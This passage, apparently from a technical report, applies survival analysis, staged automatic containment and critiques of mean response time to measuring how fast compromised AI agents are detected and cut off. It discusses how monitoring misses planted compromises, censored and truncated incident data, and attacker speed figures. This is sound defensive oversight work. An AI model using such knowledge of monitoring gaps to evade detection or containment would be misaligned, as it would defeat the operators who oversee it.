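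Whether automatic containment pays off depends on the share of alerts that are real. Suppose that wrongly stopping an agent costs €200, and stopping a compromised one without waiting for approval saves €20,000. The previous section assumed one real compromise in 100 days:

| Response to every alert | False alarms in 100 days | Cost of false stops | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, nine false alarms a day | 900 | €180,000 | €20,000 |
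| Full stop, one false alarm a week | 14 | €2,800 | €20,000 |
| Short pause, nine false alarms a day | 900 | €9,000 | €18,000 |

The third row assumes that a pause costs €10 and prevents 90% of the harm. It is worth its cost even with the noisy detector, which is the argument for a staged response:

| Stage | When | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any serious alert | Pause the agent and block its outgoing transfers | Program |
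| 2 | A second signal, or no answer from staff in five minutes | Deny the agent's own session | Program |
| 3 | Confirmed compromise | Revoke the role, stop all copies, withdraw the model if necessary | Person |

AWS supports the second stage with rules that deny a single session without affecting other users of the role. This works only if each copy of the agent has a distinct session name. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause activity they can't explain resembles the first stage, with a person in charge.

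A pause can still do damage if it interrupts the agent halfway through a payment or a database change. Teams can limit this damage by letting the agent finish or undo the current operation, but this gives the agent a few more seconds of access. A pause may also warn an attacker who has other ways in.

Human approval works best for actions that are costly or hard to undo. Podala Narasimha suggests showing the approver the exact command and its expected effect, and letting the approval expire so that nobody can reuse it for another action. Podala Narasimha also acknowledges that approval adds delay and that people tire of it.

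Automatic containment also needs a person as backup. A timer that paged an engineer whenever no block followed within 90 seconds would have gone off in all five PocketAgents failures and in none of the successes. It would also go off each time a defending agent correctly left a harmless process alone, so a team would have to count those pages as false alarms.

Each stage should have its own timestamp in the incident record. The time to first restriction, such as a pause 10 seconds after detection, is worth reporting alongside the containment latency, as is the number of unauthorised actions that took place after that restriction.

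## Estimating the distribution when some compromises are never found

Suppose a team plants ten compromises and watches each one for 24 hours. It detects seven of them, after 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 40 and 180 minutes, and never detects the other three. The mean of the seven delays is 36 minutes, and it would still be 36 minutes if the team had missed thirty compromises instead of three.

The team doesn't know the exact delay for each missed drill, only that it is longer than 24 hours. Statisticians call such a case a censored observation. An average requires exact delays, but the team can use censored observations to estimate the survival function, S(t), which is the probability that a compromise is still undetected after time t. S(t) starts at 1 and falls as compromises are detected, and the 95th percentile is the time at which it reaches 0.05. The same method works for containment, where S(t)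 is the probability that a compromise is still uncontained after time t.

Leaving out unfinished cases can greatly change a result. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied exclusions, which analysts add to a detection rule so that it doesn't fire in circumstances that cause false alarms. Long and Evans had earlier reported that changes to such rules lasted a median of 114.5 hours, but they counted only changes that someone later reversed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran included exclusions still in force and estimated that 86.7% of exclusions last longer than three years.

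### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The standard way to estimate S(t) dates from 1958, when Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, described what they called the product-limit estimate. At each time when a detection occurs, let n be the number of compromises still undetected and under watch just before it, and d the number detected. Then

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all detection times up to t

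| Time | Under watch, n | Detected, d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| 3 min | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.8 |
| 5 min | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.7 |
| 8 min | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.6 |
| 15 min | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| 40 min | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.4 |
| 180 min | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| 24 h | 3 | 0 | – | 0.3, watch ends |

The estimated median is 15 minutes, the first time at which S(t) is 0.5 or less. The median of the seven detected cases alone is 8 minutes. S(t) stays at exactly 0.5 from minute 15 until minute 40, and a rule that takes the midpoint of that interval would give a median of 27.5 minutes, so the team should state which rule it uses.

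The 90th percentile is the time at which S(t) falls to 0.1, but the curve stops at 0.3, so the correct entry is "more than 24 hours". After 24 hours, S(t) could be anything from 0 to 0.3.

The ordinary mean is undefined for the same reason. Kaplan and Meier mention an alternative that the statistician Irwin had suggested, a mean limited to a chosen time. Now usually known as the restricted mean, it counts every longer delay as equal to the limit:

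(253 + 3 × 1,440) / 10 = 457 minutes

Here 253 is the sum of the seven known delays and 1,440 is the number of minutes in 24 hours. The result is also the area under the curve up to 24 hours. It depends heavily on the limit. If the team had watched for 48 hours without detecting anything more, the restricted mean would be 889 minutes. Kaplan and Meier advise reporting S(t) at the limit alongside this mean. In this case, the team would add that 30% were still undetected at 24 hours.

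Researchers already use these methods on language-model agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how many steps agents wait before claiming a reward, and treats a run as censored if the agent has made no claim by step 20. *Many Steps into One* applies the methods to the time taken to detect that an agent's stored shortcut is out of date. Its results show why the share of undetected cases is hard to interpret without knowing how long each case was observed. The cases its CUSUM detector had not detected all began near the end of the recording, with at most 192 uses remaining. Rules based on simple counters left some shortcuts undetected for 39,467 uses.

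### A drill cut short

So far, simple counting gives the same curve, because three misses out of ten is 30%. Now suppose the controller ended one of the missed drills after 10 minutes because staff needed the server for an unrelated repair. Nobody would know whether the monitoring would have detected that compromise within 24 hours.

| Share undetected after | Drill counted as missed | Drill left out | Kaplan–Meier |
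|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 40 min | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 180 min to 24 h | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The difference arises at minute 15, when only five compromises are still being watched, so one detection lowers the curve by a fifth, from 0.6 to 0.48. Counting the stopped drill as missed assumes that it would have stayed undetected all day, and leaving it out discards its ten minutes of observation. The restricted mean falls from 457 to 376 minutes.

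The error can be far larger when many cases end early. In Kaplan and Meier's example, 1,100 items go on test, and 250 of them drop out after surviving one year. The estimated chance of surviving two years is 12.7%, but leaving out the 250 lowers it to 1.8%.

The method assumes that the reason for stopping a case has nothing to do with how long it would have lasted. This is true if a drill stops for an unrelated repair, but not if a controller steps in just before a responder shuts down a customer service, because containment was probably moments away. If the team treats that drill as an ordinary censored case, it will overestimate containment latency. The team can spot this problem by recording why each drill ended early.

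Real compromises can also end before anyone detects them, for instance when an intruder finishes copying data and leaves. If the team treats these cases as censored, S(t) describes how long detection would take if intruders never left. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator for agents whose runs can end in several ways. Here, the estimator would separately estimate the shares of compromises that end in detection and in the intruder leaving. The paper finds that evaluations seldom record each attempt and its outcome in enough detail to use this estimator.

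### How uncertain the percentiles are

A confidence interval for the median requires only counting. Each drill's delay is equally likely to fall above or below the true median. In ten drills, the chance that at most one delay falls below it is 11/1,024, or 1.1%, and the chance that at most one falls above it is the same. The true median therefore lies between the second-shortest and second-longest delays with 97.9% confidence.

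In the ten original drills, the second-shortest delay is 3 minutes and the second-longest is from a missed drill, so the interval runs from 3 minutes to more than 24 hours. The estimate is 15 minutes, but ten drills are too few to say whether the typical delay is minutes or more than a day.

The same counting method gives 98.7% confidence that the 90th percentile is at least 180 minutes, but it gives no upper limit. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share still undetected after 24 hours is 7% to 65%. With 100 complete drills, the 95th percentile lies between the 91st-shortest delay and the longest, with about 97% confidence. If several of the 100 compromises go undetected, the upper limit is again "more than 24 hours".

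When some drills end early, the team can use the variance formula that Kaplan and Meier give, which resembles an older one by Greenwood:

variance of S(t) = S(t)² × sum of d / (n × (n − d)) over all detection times up to t

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and S(t) plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. The interval for the median consists of all times at which the interval for S(t) includes 0.5. With the drill that ended after 10 minutes, the median's interval runs from 5 minutes to more than 24 hours. The approximation is rough for such a small sample. For example, the interval for S(t) at 24 hours is −0.04 to 0.52, although a probability can't be negative.

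A logarithmic transformation keeps the range between 0 and 1. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) uses one to compare how quickly groups of website owners fixed a problem after a warning.

### When to pool scenarios

Suppose the seven detected drills all used planted instructions and the three missed ones all used stolen tokens. The pooled figure of 30% undetected then describes neither scenario. If both scenarios were equally easy to detect, the chance that all three misses would be token drills is 1 in 120. That is good evidence for separate curves if the team planned the comparison in advance, but weak evidence if it tried many groupings until one stood out.

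Epidemiologists have the same problem with delays such as the time from infection to symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) recommends separate estimates where there is reason to expect groups to differ. For agents, such reasons include a different log, detection rule or paging route. Two injected instructions that differ only in wording and go through the same monitoring are good candidates for pooling.

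Separate curves have wide intervals because each uses fewer drills. Three misses in three drills are still compatible with a true detection rate of up to 63%. That uncertainty is a reason to run more token drills rather than pool them with easier ones, which would hide it.

Cases within a pool may also resemble each other. The website study found that sites with the same owner tended to behave alike, so it gave them less weight to keep one large owner from dominating the curve. Several drills on the same agent in one night should each get less weight for the same reason. The study also compared its curves at fixed times, because its data did not meet the assumptions of the usual test for comparing whole curves. A team could compare scenarios at one hour and 24 hours, provided it chose those times in advance.

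If the team wants one overall figure, it can weight the drills by how often it expects each scenario in practice. Kaplan and Meier warn that averaging separate curves from very small samples tends to bias the result.

### Real incidents with uncertain start dates

Investigators of a real compromise often know only a range for when it started, whereas the start of a drill is known exactly. Hugging Face's detection delay in July, for example, was between 43 h 22 min and 57 h 36 min if detection came on the Monday. A duration known only to lie within a range is called interval-censored.

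Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, showed how to estimate the distribution from any mixture of exact times, ranges and lower limits. For censored data, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Divide the possible delays into intervals and give each the same probability.
2. Share each incident among the intervals it could belong to, in proportion to their current probabilities.
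3. Average these shares over all incidents to get new probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

In an example with five incidents, two had delays under 1 hour, one took 1 to 4 hours, and one took 4 to 24 hours. The fifth has an uncertain start and could have taken anything up to 4 hours. In the first round, the procedure divides the fifth incident equally between the two shorter intervals, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three intervals. In the next round, the shortest interval gets 62.5% of the fifth incident because it is now more probable, and the probabilities become 0.525, 0.275 and 0.2. With further rounds, they settle at 0.533, 0.267 and 0.2. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data* (Belzile, 2026) describes free software that does this calculation.

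Public breach data contain many such ranges. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (Xu and Nguyen, 2022) uses 2,123 breach reports filed in California. The mean time to identify a breach was 102 days and the median 20, but 37% of the reports lacked the breach date or the identification date. Xu and Nguyen filled the gaps with a statistical model. Of the 1,505 reports up to 2018, 392 had the breach date and the reporting date but not the identification date. A company can hardly report a breach before identifying it, so each of these 392 reports gives a range for the time to identification that Turnbull's method could use directly.

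A default date can make a range of possible dates look like an exact one. In *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, Sangari and Dallal (2022) found large spikes of incidents on 1 January in most years, and assumed that the databases used this date whenever only the year was known.

A similar error can occur when a compromise is older than the logs. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and the oldest entry already shows unauthorised activity, the delay is at least 90 days, so the case is censored. Recording the oldest log's date as the start would wrongly treat the delay as exactly 90 days. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) corrected a dataset with this problem while studying how long to keep watching for signs of a known attack, such as a hostile address. The best watching time was longer after the correction.

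### Why recent delays look short

A missed drill is in the data as a censored observation because the team knows it took place, but a real compromise that nobody has detected isn't in the data. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) describe the same situation in medicine in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*. Researchers learned of patients only once they developed AIDS, and then worked out when they had been infected. Such data are right-truncated, meaning that long delays are missing.

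Suppose ten compromises begin every month. The team detects five in the same month, three a month later and two after two months, so the true mean delay is 0.7 months. On 31 March its records look like this:

| Month of start | Same month | One month later | Two months later | Detected so far | Mean delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0.7 months |
| February | 5 | 3 | Not yet | 8 | 0.38 months |
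| March | 5 | Not yet | Not yet | 5 | 0 |

Detection seems to have become dramatically faster, but nothing has changed. The later months have simply had no time to produce slow cases.

Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, solved the problem by working backwards in time. Sangari and Dallal's formula for cyber incidents also starts with the longest delays:

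1. Only January's compromises are old enough to show a two-month delay. Two of the ten took that long, so 80% take one month or less.
2. February's eight detections should therefore be 80% of its total, which makes ten. Of the 20 compromises from January and February, six took one month, or 30%.
3. The other 50% take less than a month, so March's five detections imply a total of ten.

The corrected mean is 0.7 months, as it should be. In Sangari and Dallal's data, the raw counts of cyber incidents had recently declined, while the corrected counts rose. They measured delays until public reporting, which can be much later than detection. The delays also changed over the years, which makes the correction less reliable. When they tested the correction against later data, it predicted too few incidents for recent months in one year and generally too many in the next.

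Grouping compromises by the month of detection doesn't reliably solve the problem. The ten detected in March have the correct mean delay, 0.7 months, only because the number of new compromises is steady. If 10 begin in January, 20 in February and 40 in March, the team detects 28 in March, 20 of which began that month. The mean delay for the 28 is 0.36 months, although detection is no faster than before. Charniga and colleagues call this dynamical bias and recommend grouping by start date, then correcting for truncation. More simply, a team could wait until each start month has had the same follow-up time before comparing them.

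### Sweeps find the long-lasting cases

Some organisations search all their systems for compromises every few months. Suppose ten compromises begin each day, of which nine last one day and one lasts 30 days. On any given day, nine short compromises and 30 long ones are active. A perfect sweep would find all 39, and 77% of them would be long, although only 10% of all compromises are. Because of this length bias, the compromises found would last 23 days on average, while the true mean is 3.9 days.

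If the team knows how long each compromise would have lasted, it can correct the bias by weighting each one by 1 divided by its duration. Usually it doesn't know, because the sweep ends the compromise, on average about halfway through. Searching old logs for compromises that have already ended gives a fairer sample. Truncation makes delays look shorter and sweeps make them look longer, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so the team should record how each compromise was found.

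A related problem is that a new detector may catch compromises that began before it was running. If it starts on 1 March and on 6 March catches a compromise that began on 9 February, the delay is 25 days, but the detector was running for only five of them. Kaplan and Meier's method allows for such late entries. The case counts towards n, the number under watch, only from day 20 to day 25.

### The compromises nobody finds

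No correction can show how many real compromises are never detected. If ten more compromises began each month and were never detected, the table for January to March would be the same. The corrected estimate is that 50% of the compromises detected within two months are detected in their first month. The share of all compromises detected in their first month could be far lower. Kalbfleisch found the same limit in data on people who developed AIDS after blood transfusions. The data did not reliably show how many people were infected in total, or the percentiles of the time to illness.

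The team knows how many compromises it planted as drills, so it can measure the fraction that monitoring detects and use it to estimate the total number of real compromises. If monitoring detects 70% of drills within 24 hours and has detected 14 real compromises that quickly, a rough estimate of the total is 14 / 0.7 = 20. The interval of 7% to 65% undetected gives a range of 15 to 40. This range is valid only if real compromises are as easy to detect as the drills. If they are half as likely to be detected within 24 hours, the estimate of 20 becomes 40.

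Later audits can find and date compromises that monitoring missed, as Anthropic's search of 141,006 evaluation runs did. They can also help estimate the total number of compromises. Suppose monitoring detected 12 compromises in a period, and an audit that ignored those alerts found ten, six of which monitoring had also detected. Monitoring therefore caught 60% of the compromises the audit found, which suggests a total of 12 / 0.6 = 20, including four that neither search found. This method, known as capture–recapture, works only if the two searches are independent. Both searches miss compromises that leave no trace in the logs, so the true total is probably higher.

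How people discover problems also depends on which problems earlier checks have removed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working LLM agent system, reports that people discovered about 70% of these failures by reading the system's output. Software tests discovered almost none, but this doesn't show that the tests were useless, because any failure they caught never became silent.

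Warnings from outsiders can reveal compromises that leave no sign in the operator's records, but they are more likely when a compromise harms someone who notices and knows whom to contact. To estimate how quickly the operator's own monitoring works, the team should treat a case reported by an outsider as censored at the time of the warning, because the monitoring had not detected it by then. If outsiders mostly report conspicuous compromises that the monitoring would soon have detected anyway, the estimated detection times will be too long.

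## Why the mean response time hides the damaging cases

An estimate of S(t) describes the whole spread of a team's exposure times, but managers usually ask for a single number, and most teams give them the mean. Suppose two teams both have a mean exposure time of 31.9 minutes. Team A ends 95% of its compromises in 2 minutes and the other 5% in 600 minutes, while Team B ends every compromise in 31.9 minutes.

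Team A loses 5% of its cases whether the attacker needs 10 minutes or 60 to reach the objective. Team B loses all of its cases if the attacker needs 10 minutes and none if the attacker needs 60. If damage grows with the square of time, Team A's expected damage is about 18 times Team B's. Which team is safer therefore depends on how damage builds up during a compromise.

### Damage rate times survival

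Let r(t) be the damage per minute at t minutes after the first unauthorised action, and let S(t) be the probability that the agent still has access at that point. The tenth minute does harm only if the compromise lasts that long, so on average it contributes r(10) × S(10). Adding up all the minutes gives

expected damage = ∫₀^∞ r(t) S(t) dt

With a constant rate c, this is c times the area under S(t), and that area is the mean. For Team A, S(t) is 1 for the first 2 minutes, 0.05 until minute 600, and 0 after that. The area is 2 + 0.05 × 598 = 31.9 minutes.

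The rate r(t) has to be the average among compromises still running at time t. Suppose half of compromises are noisy and copy 1,000 records a minute for 5 minutes, while the other half are quiet and copy 10 records a minute for 500 minutes. Each compromise copies 5,000 records. Multiplying the average starting rate (505 records a minute) by the mean duration (252.5 minutes) gives about 127,500 records, roughly 25 times the true figure. The integral gives the right answer if r(t) drops from 505 to 10 after the fifth minute, when only the quiet compromises are still running.

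### Three ways damage can grow

The table uses the agent from the first section, which copies 1,500 records a minute.

| How damage grows | Team A, per compromise | Team B, per compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, unlimited records | 47,850 records | 47,850 records |
| Single harm at minute 60 | 5% chance | None |
| Single harm at minute 10 | 5% chance | Certain |
| Square of the exposure time | 18,004 units | 1,018 units |
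| Constant rate, only 15,000 records to take | 3,600 records | 15,000 records |

If a compromised agent does damage at a constant rate, the mean is all a team needs to calculate the expected total, but it doesn't show which cases cause the damage. A post by Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, gives a simple way to calculate the share due to the slow cases. A team can sort the times, add up those below a chosen percentile, divide by the total, and subtract the result from 1. For Team A, the slowest 5% of compromises account for 30 of the 31.9 minutes, and so for 94% of the records.

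Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, finds the same length bias in outages that affects sweeps. If a customer arrives at a random moment during an outage, the expected length of that outage is E[X²]/E[X], the mean of the squared durations divided by the mean duration. This is 564 minutes for Team A and 31.9 minutes for Team B. In Brooker's example, the median outage is 30 minutes, the 99th percentile is 600 minutes, and the mean is just over an hour, but the outage a customer arrives in lasts about six hours on average. The formula printed in the post has an extra 2 in the denominator, so it gives the expected time remaining in the outage, about three hours.

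When a single event causes all the damage, as when an agent deletes a backup at minute m, expected damage equals the harm from that event times S(m), and the rest of the curve doesn't matter. If Team A cut its slow cases from 600 minutes to 300, its mean would fall to 16.9 minutes, but an attacker who needs an hour would still succeed in 5% of cases.

Damage grows with the square of the response time if, for instance, the agent takes over new machines at a steady rate and copies data from each at a steady rate. Expected damage is then proportional to the mean of the squared response times, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. The two teams have the same mean, so their expected damage differs only because of the variance, which is zero for Team B.

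Damage can level off. At 1,500 records a minute, a database of 15,000 records is empty after ten minutes, and further delay adds no damage. Expected damage is then 1,500 times the restricted mean with a limit of ten minutes. Speeding up the fast cases is worthwhile here. Cutting them from 2 minutes to 1 would reduce Team A's expected loss from 3,600 records to 2,175, although its ordinary mean would fall by less than a minute.

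### How quickly attackers reach their objective

Team A loses 5% of its cases to any attacker who needs between 2 and 600 minutes. Team B loses every case to an attacker who needs less than 31.9 minutes and none to a slower one. If all attackers need between 2 and 600 minutes, Team B is safer only when fewer than 5% of them need less than 31.9 minutes.

The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that the average "breakout time" of criminal intruders, the time from first access to moving to another system, fell to 29 minutes in 2025. Breakout is a step towards the intruder's objective. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the intruder began copying data out within four minutes. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

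Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) reports that "in the fastest attacks", data theft occurred 72 minutes after first access. This was four times faster than a year earlier, which implies a time of nearly five hours then. According to SecurityBrief Asia (2026), the figure comes from more than 750 major incidents investigated by the company's response unit, Unit 42.

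| Time available to the defender | Team A loses | Team B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 27 s, CrowdStrike's fastest breakout | All | All |
| 4 min, start of data theft in one CrowdStrike case | 5% | All |
| 29 min, CrowdStrike's average breakout | 5% | All |
| 72 min, Unit 42's fastest attacks | 5% | None |
| 36 h 50 min, copying of Hugging Face's test data in July | None | None |

The average breakout time of 29 minutes also hides the dangerous cases, which for a defender are the short ones. If breakout times have a long tail, as most durations do, more than half of the intrusions were probably faster than 29 minutes. A defender would learn more from the 5th percentile of breakout times than from the average.

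Vendors also select their cases. An incident-response firm sees only the intrusions that clients hire it to investigate, and these are more likely to be serious. Every company quoted here also sells faster detection. Their figures are weak evidence of how many attackers need only minutes, though they are good evidence that some do. The figures also cover intruders in general, most of whom never interact with an AI agent.

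Some harms have no threshold. CrowdStrike counted nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in one case of "LLMjacking", in which thieves use someone else's access to language models and leave the owner with the bill. An agent that makes one call every two seconds would need more than four and a half days to make that many. The owner is billed from the first request, so even a two-minute response would have come too late to prevent the cost.

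### Heavy tails

Team A's slow cases all take 600 minutes, but real slow cases have no such fixed length. The Pareto distribution is a standard model for durations that can be extremely long. With a shortest time of 10 minutes,

S(t) = (10/t)ᵏ for t ≥ 10

where a smaller k means a heavier tail. At k = 1, half of the compromises that have lasted an hour will last two, and half of those that have lasted a day will last two days. The mean is 10k/(k − 1) minutes if k is greater than 1, and otherwise infinite. The variance is finite only if k is greater than 2.

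| k | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 min | 27 min | 46 min | 15 min | Finite |
| 1.5 | 16 min | 74 min | 215 min | 30 min | Infinite |
| 1 | 20 min | 200 min | 1,000 min | Infinite | Infinite |

The mean can be infinite even though every response time is finite. At k = 1, the stretch from 10 to 100 minutes adds 23 minutes to the area under S(t), the stretch from 100 to 1,000 adds another 23, and so does every further factor of ten. In practice, every compromise ends by the time the agent is retired, which limits the response time and makes the true mean finite. But the mean depends on that limit, which the team probably doesn't know. With a limit of one day the mean is 60 minutes, and with a limit of one year it is 119.

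Infinite variance makes the quarterly mean unreliable even when the true mean is finite. Take k = 1.5, where the true mean is 30 minutes, and a team that handles 20 compromises a quarter. The slowest case takes less than 44 minutes in one quarter out of ten, and more than 331 minutes in another one out of ten. The quarterly mean averages about 19 minutes when the slowest case takes 44, and about 40 when it takes 331. A manager comparing two such quarters would see the mean response time double, although the defence hasn't changed.

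Collecting more cases reduces the typical error of the mean only slowly. To halve it, a team needs four times as many cases when the variance is finite and eight times as many when k = 1.5.

It is uncertain whether real incident durations have tails this heavy. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a post on a blog about software failures, argues that if most of a reader's downtime comes from a few long incidents rather than many short ones, durations probably follow a power law like the Pareto distribution. The author believes that durations do follow a power law, and that observed trends in MTTR therefore carry no useful information.

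The test can't establish that much, because other distributions, such as the log-normal, also pass it. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the durations form a bell curve. A log-normal with a median of 70 minutes and a 95th percentile of 548 minutes has a finite mean and variance, yet the slowest 11% of incidents account for half of the total time. The sample average converges at the usual rate, but a team may need many years of incidents before it is reliable.

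### Davidovič's simulation

Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report that Google published in 2021, tested whether the mean would reveal a real improvement. Davidovič, a Google engineer, used outage records from three unnamed companies. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. Draw two random groups of incidents from the same company.
2. Shorten every incident in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that always works.
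3. Subtract the mean of the shortened group from the mean of the other.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the improvement shows.

Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, gives the size of the data, and FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, from a vendor of incident software, quotes the results:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, all years | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
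| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Simulations in which MTTR got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Simulations in which MTTR improved by at least 15 min | 49% | 50% | 64% |

A tool that shortened every incident looked harmful in two out of five simulations for Company B. A rough calculation gives the same result. Company B's median was 67 minutes and its 95th percentile was 528, so a log-normal distribution with those values would have a mean of about 147 minutes and a standard deviation of about 288. A 10% improvement would shorten the mean by 15 minutes. With about 50 incidents in each group, half of the 2019 total, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 54 minutes. Chance alone would make the improved group look worse 39% of the time.

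jabenninghoff, in *Measuring Incident Duration*, an analysis by someone who works with security incident data, lists further findings from the report. The mean sometimes improved noticeably when nothing had changed. The median and the 95th percentile did not reliably reveal the improvement either. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, did so only with at least 500 incidents.

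But jabenninghoff objects to the conclusion that teams should give up on durations, and simulated larger improvements using a distribution close to Company B's. Success meant a lower geometric mean and a statistically significant difference:

| True reduction | Incidents in each group | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

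At 100 incidents a year, confirming a 10% reduction would take 40 years of data from before the change and 40 from after it. Confirming a halving would take one year of each. Automating containment can produce a reduction that large, as in the payroll example, where the automatic response cut exposure from 22 minutes to less than 11. A team that ran 100 drills before such a change and 100 after would very probably see the reduction, provided its times are no more spread out than Company B's.

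The geometric mean has a serious drawback for security because it gives little weight to slow cases. Team A's geometric mean is 2.7 minutes and Team B's is 31.9 minutes. If damage grows with the square of time, halving the duration of all Team A's 600-minute cases would cut its expected damage by three quarters but lower its geometric mean by only 3%.

### From outages to compromises

Nash leads the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), the largest study of incident durations, which collects public reports of software failures. Its 2021 report covered 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. Companies resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours, and the rest formed a long tail, according to InfoQ. By 2022, the collection had grown to nearly 10,000 reports.

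In the talk *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) described a repeat of Davidovič's simulation on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. MTTR got worse about a third of the time, even though the simulated improvement was always 10%. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash reports that the results for one company with thousands of incidents were much closer to 10%, but still sometimes wrong.

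VOID also compared duration with severity and found no meaningful correlation. One company's average for one quarter looked terrible because a minor job, updating logs, had taken 116 hours. Verica concludes that it is time to retire MTTR.

Both studies concern outages, in which nobody is trying to stay hidden or finish a theft. The simulation result still applies to agent compromises because it depends only on having few cases and widely spread times, and compromises have both. Nash's complaint that durations are "fuzzy on both ends" applies even more strongly, as the July intrusion showed. The studies' medians and percentiles do not carry over, because companies usually notice an outage soon after it starts, while a compromise can go unnoticed for months. Response times for compromises therefore probably have a heavier tail. Some compromises also never enter the data, as the previous section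 discussed.

The lack of a link between duration and severity is harder to judge. If compromises also showed no link, exposure time would be a poor guide to damage, and a team would do better to limit what each agent can reach. Within a single compromise, longer exposure does at least as much harm as shorter exposure. But agents differ in what they can access. One may be able to read a lunch menu and another the payroll, and this difference could easily matter more than an hour of exposure. Severity labels on status pages are also coarse, and each company assigns them by its own rules. A team can check its own cases by plotting the damage from each compromise against its exposure time, separately for agents with similar access.

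### The case for the mean

Brooker (2017) argues in *Is the Mean Really Useless?* that critics of the mean have gone too far. Multiplying the mean by the number of cases gives the total, which is impossible with a median or percentile. For the ten response times in the first section, the mean of 32 minutes gives the correct total of 320 minutes, while the median of 8.5 would give 85. If an engineer works on each incident from start to finish, a manager who plans with the median will schedule about a quarter of the hours needed.

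Capacity depends on the mean for the same reason. In Brooker's example, a server handles 99% of requests in 1 millisecond and 1% in a second. Its mean is 10.99 milliseconds, so it can handle about 91 requests a second, one at a time, rather than the 1,000 you would calculate from the median.

Little's law also requires the mean. The average number of open cases equals their arrival rate times the mean time each stays open. In the analyst's queue described earlier, 72 alerts a day with a mean of 20 minutes each, including the wait, leave one alert open on average. Replacing the mean with a percentile does not give a percentile of the number open.

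The mean can also need less data than the 95th percentile. With 100 incidents from a distribution like Company B's, the standard error is about 19% of the estimate for the mean and about 26% for the 95th percentile, so a team would need nearly twice as many incidents to estimate the percentile as precisely. The median's standard error is slightly lower than the mean's, at 16%. The mean loses its advantage over the 95th percentile when the tail is very heavy, since at k = 1.5 it has no finite standard error.

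You can't work out total exposure from the mean response time unless you also know the number of cases. Over 100 compromises, Team A has 3,190 minutes of exposure, a mean of 31.9. If it installs a filter that prevents 50 of the quick ones, the total drops to 3,090 minutes, but the mean rises to 61.8. Anyone who judged the team by its mean would conclude that the filter had made things worse.

### What medians and percentiles leave out

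Replacing the mean with another single number does not solve the problem. Team A's median and 95th percentile are both 2 minutes, because exactly 95% of its cases finish by then, but its 96th percentile is 600 minutes. Team A would therefore meet a target of ten minutes at the 95th percentile, even though that target excludes every case in which it loses the data.

The 99th percentile does show the slow cases, at 600 minutes for Team A and 31.9 for Team B. But it makes Team A look worse in every respect, because it doesn't show that A stops most attacks long before B does. It also doesn't show whether the slowest case took ten hours or ten weeks.

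When an attacker needs a minimum time m to do damage, the most useful single figure is S(m), the share of compromises that last longer than m. This figure depends on a guess about m, and for Team B it goes from 0 to 100% as m falls from 32 minutes to 31. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a handbook page on outages, sets targets of a mean under 30 minutes and more than 80% of serious incidents mitigated within 30 minutes, and separately counts those that take more than 60. Team A would miss the target for the mean by 1.9 minutes, meet the 80% target, and have five cases in every hundred that take more than 60 minutes. Team B would miss both targets and have no cases that take more than 60 minutes.

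When there are only a few slow cases, a team can also read each one. Nash recommends investigating individual incidents over tracking averages, and FireHydrant advises looking at what made an outlier different. If all five of Team A's 600-minute cases began at night and waited in the same unread mailbox, the team can fix the cause without statistics.

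## Reporting the figures and setting targets

A team that can't rely on one number has to report several, and they fit on one page. The example company has 200 support agents, and all its data are invented.

### A one-page report

| Item | Entry for the quarter (invented) |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | From the first unauthorised action to the first correct alert that reaches someone able to act |
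| Containment latency | From that alert until the agent, its copies and its credentials have no access left |
| Exposure time | The sum of the two |
| Cases | 100 drills with random starts and a 24-hour watch |
| Real compromises | 2, told separately and not in the figures |
| Never detected | 4 of 100 drills (95% interval 1% to 10%) |
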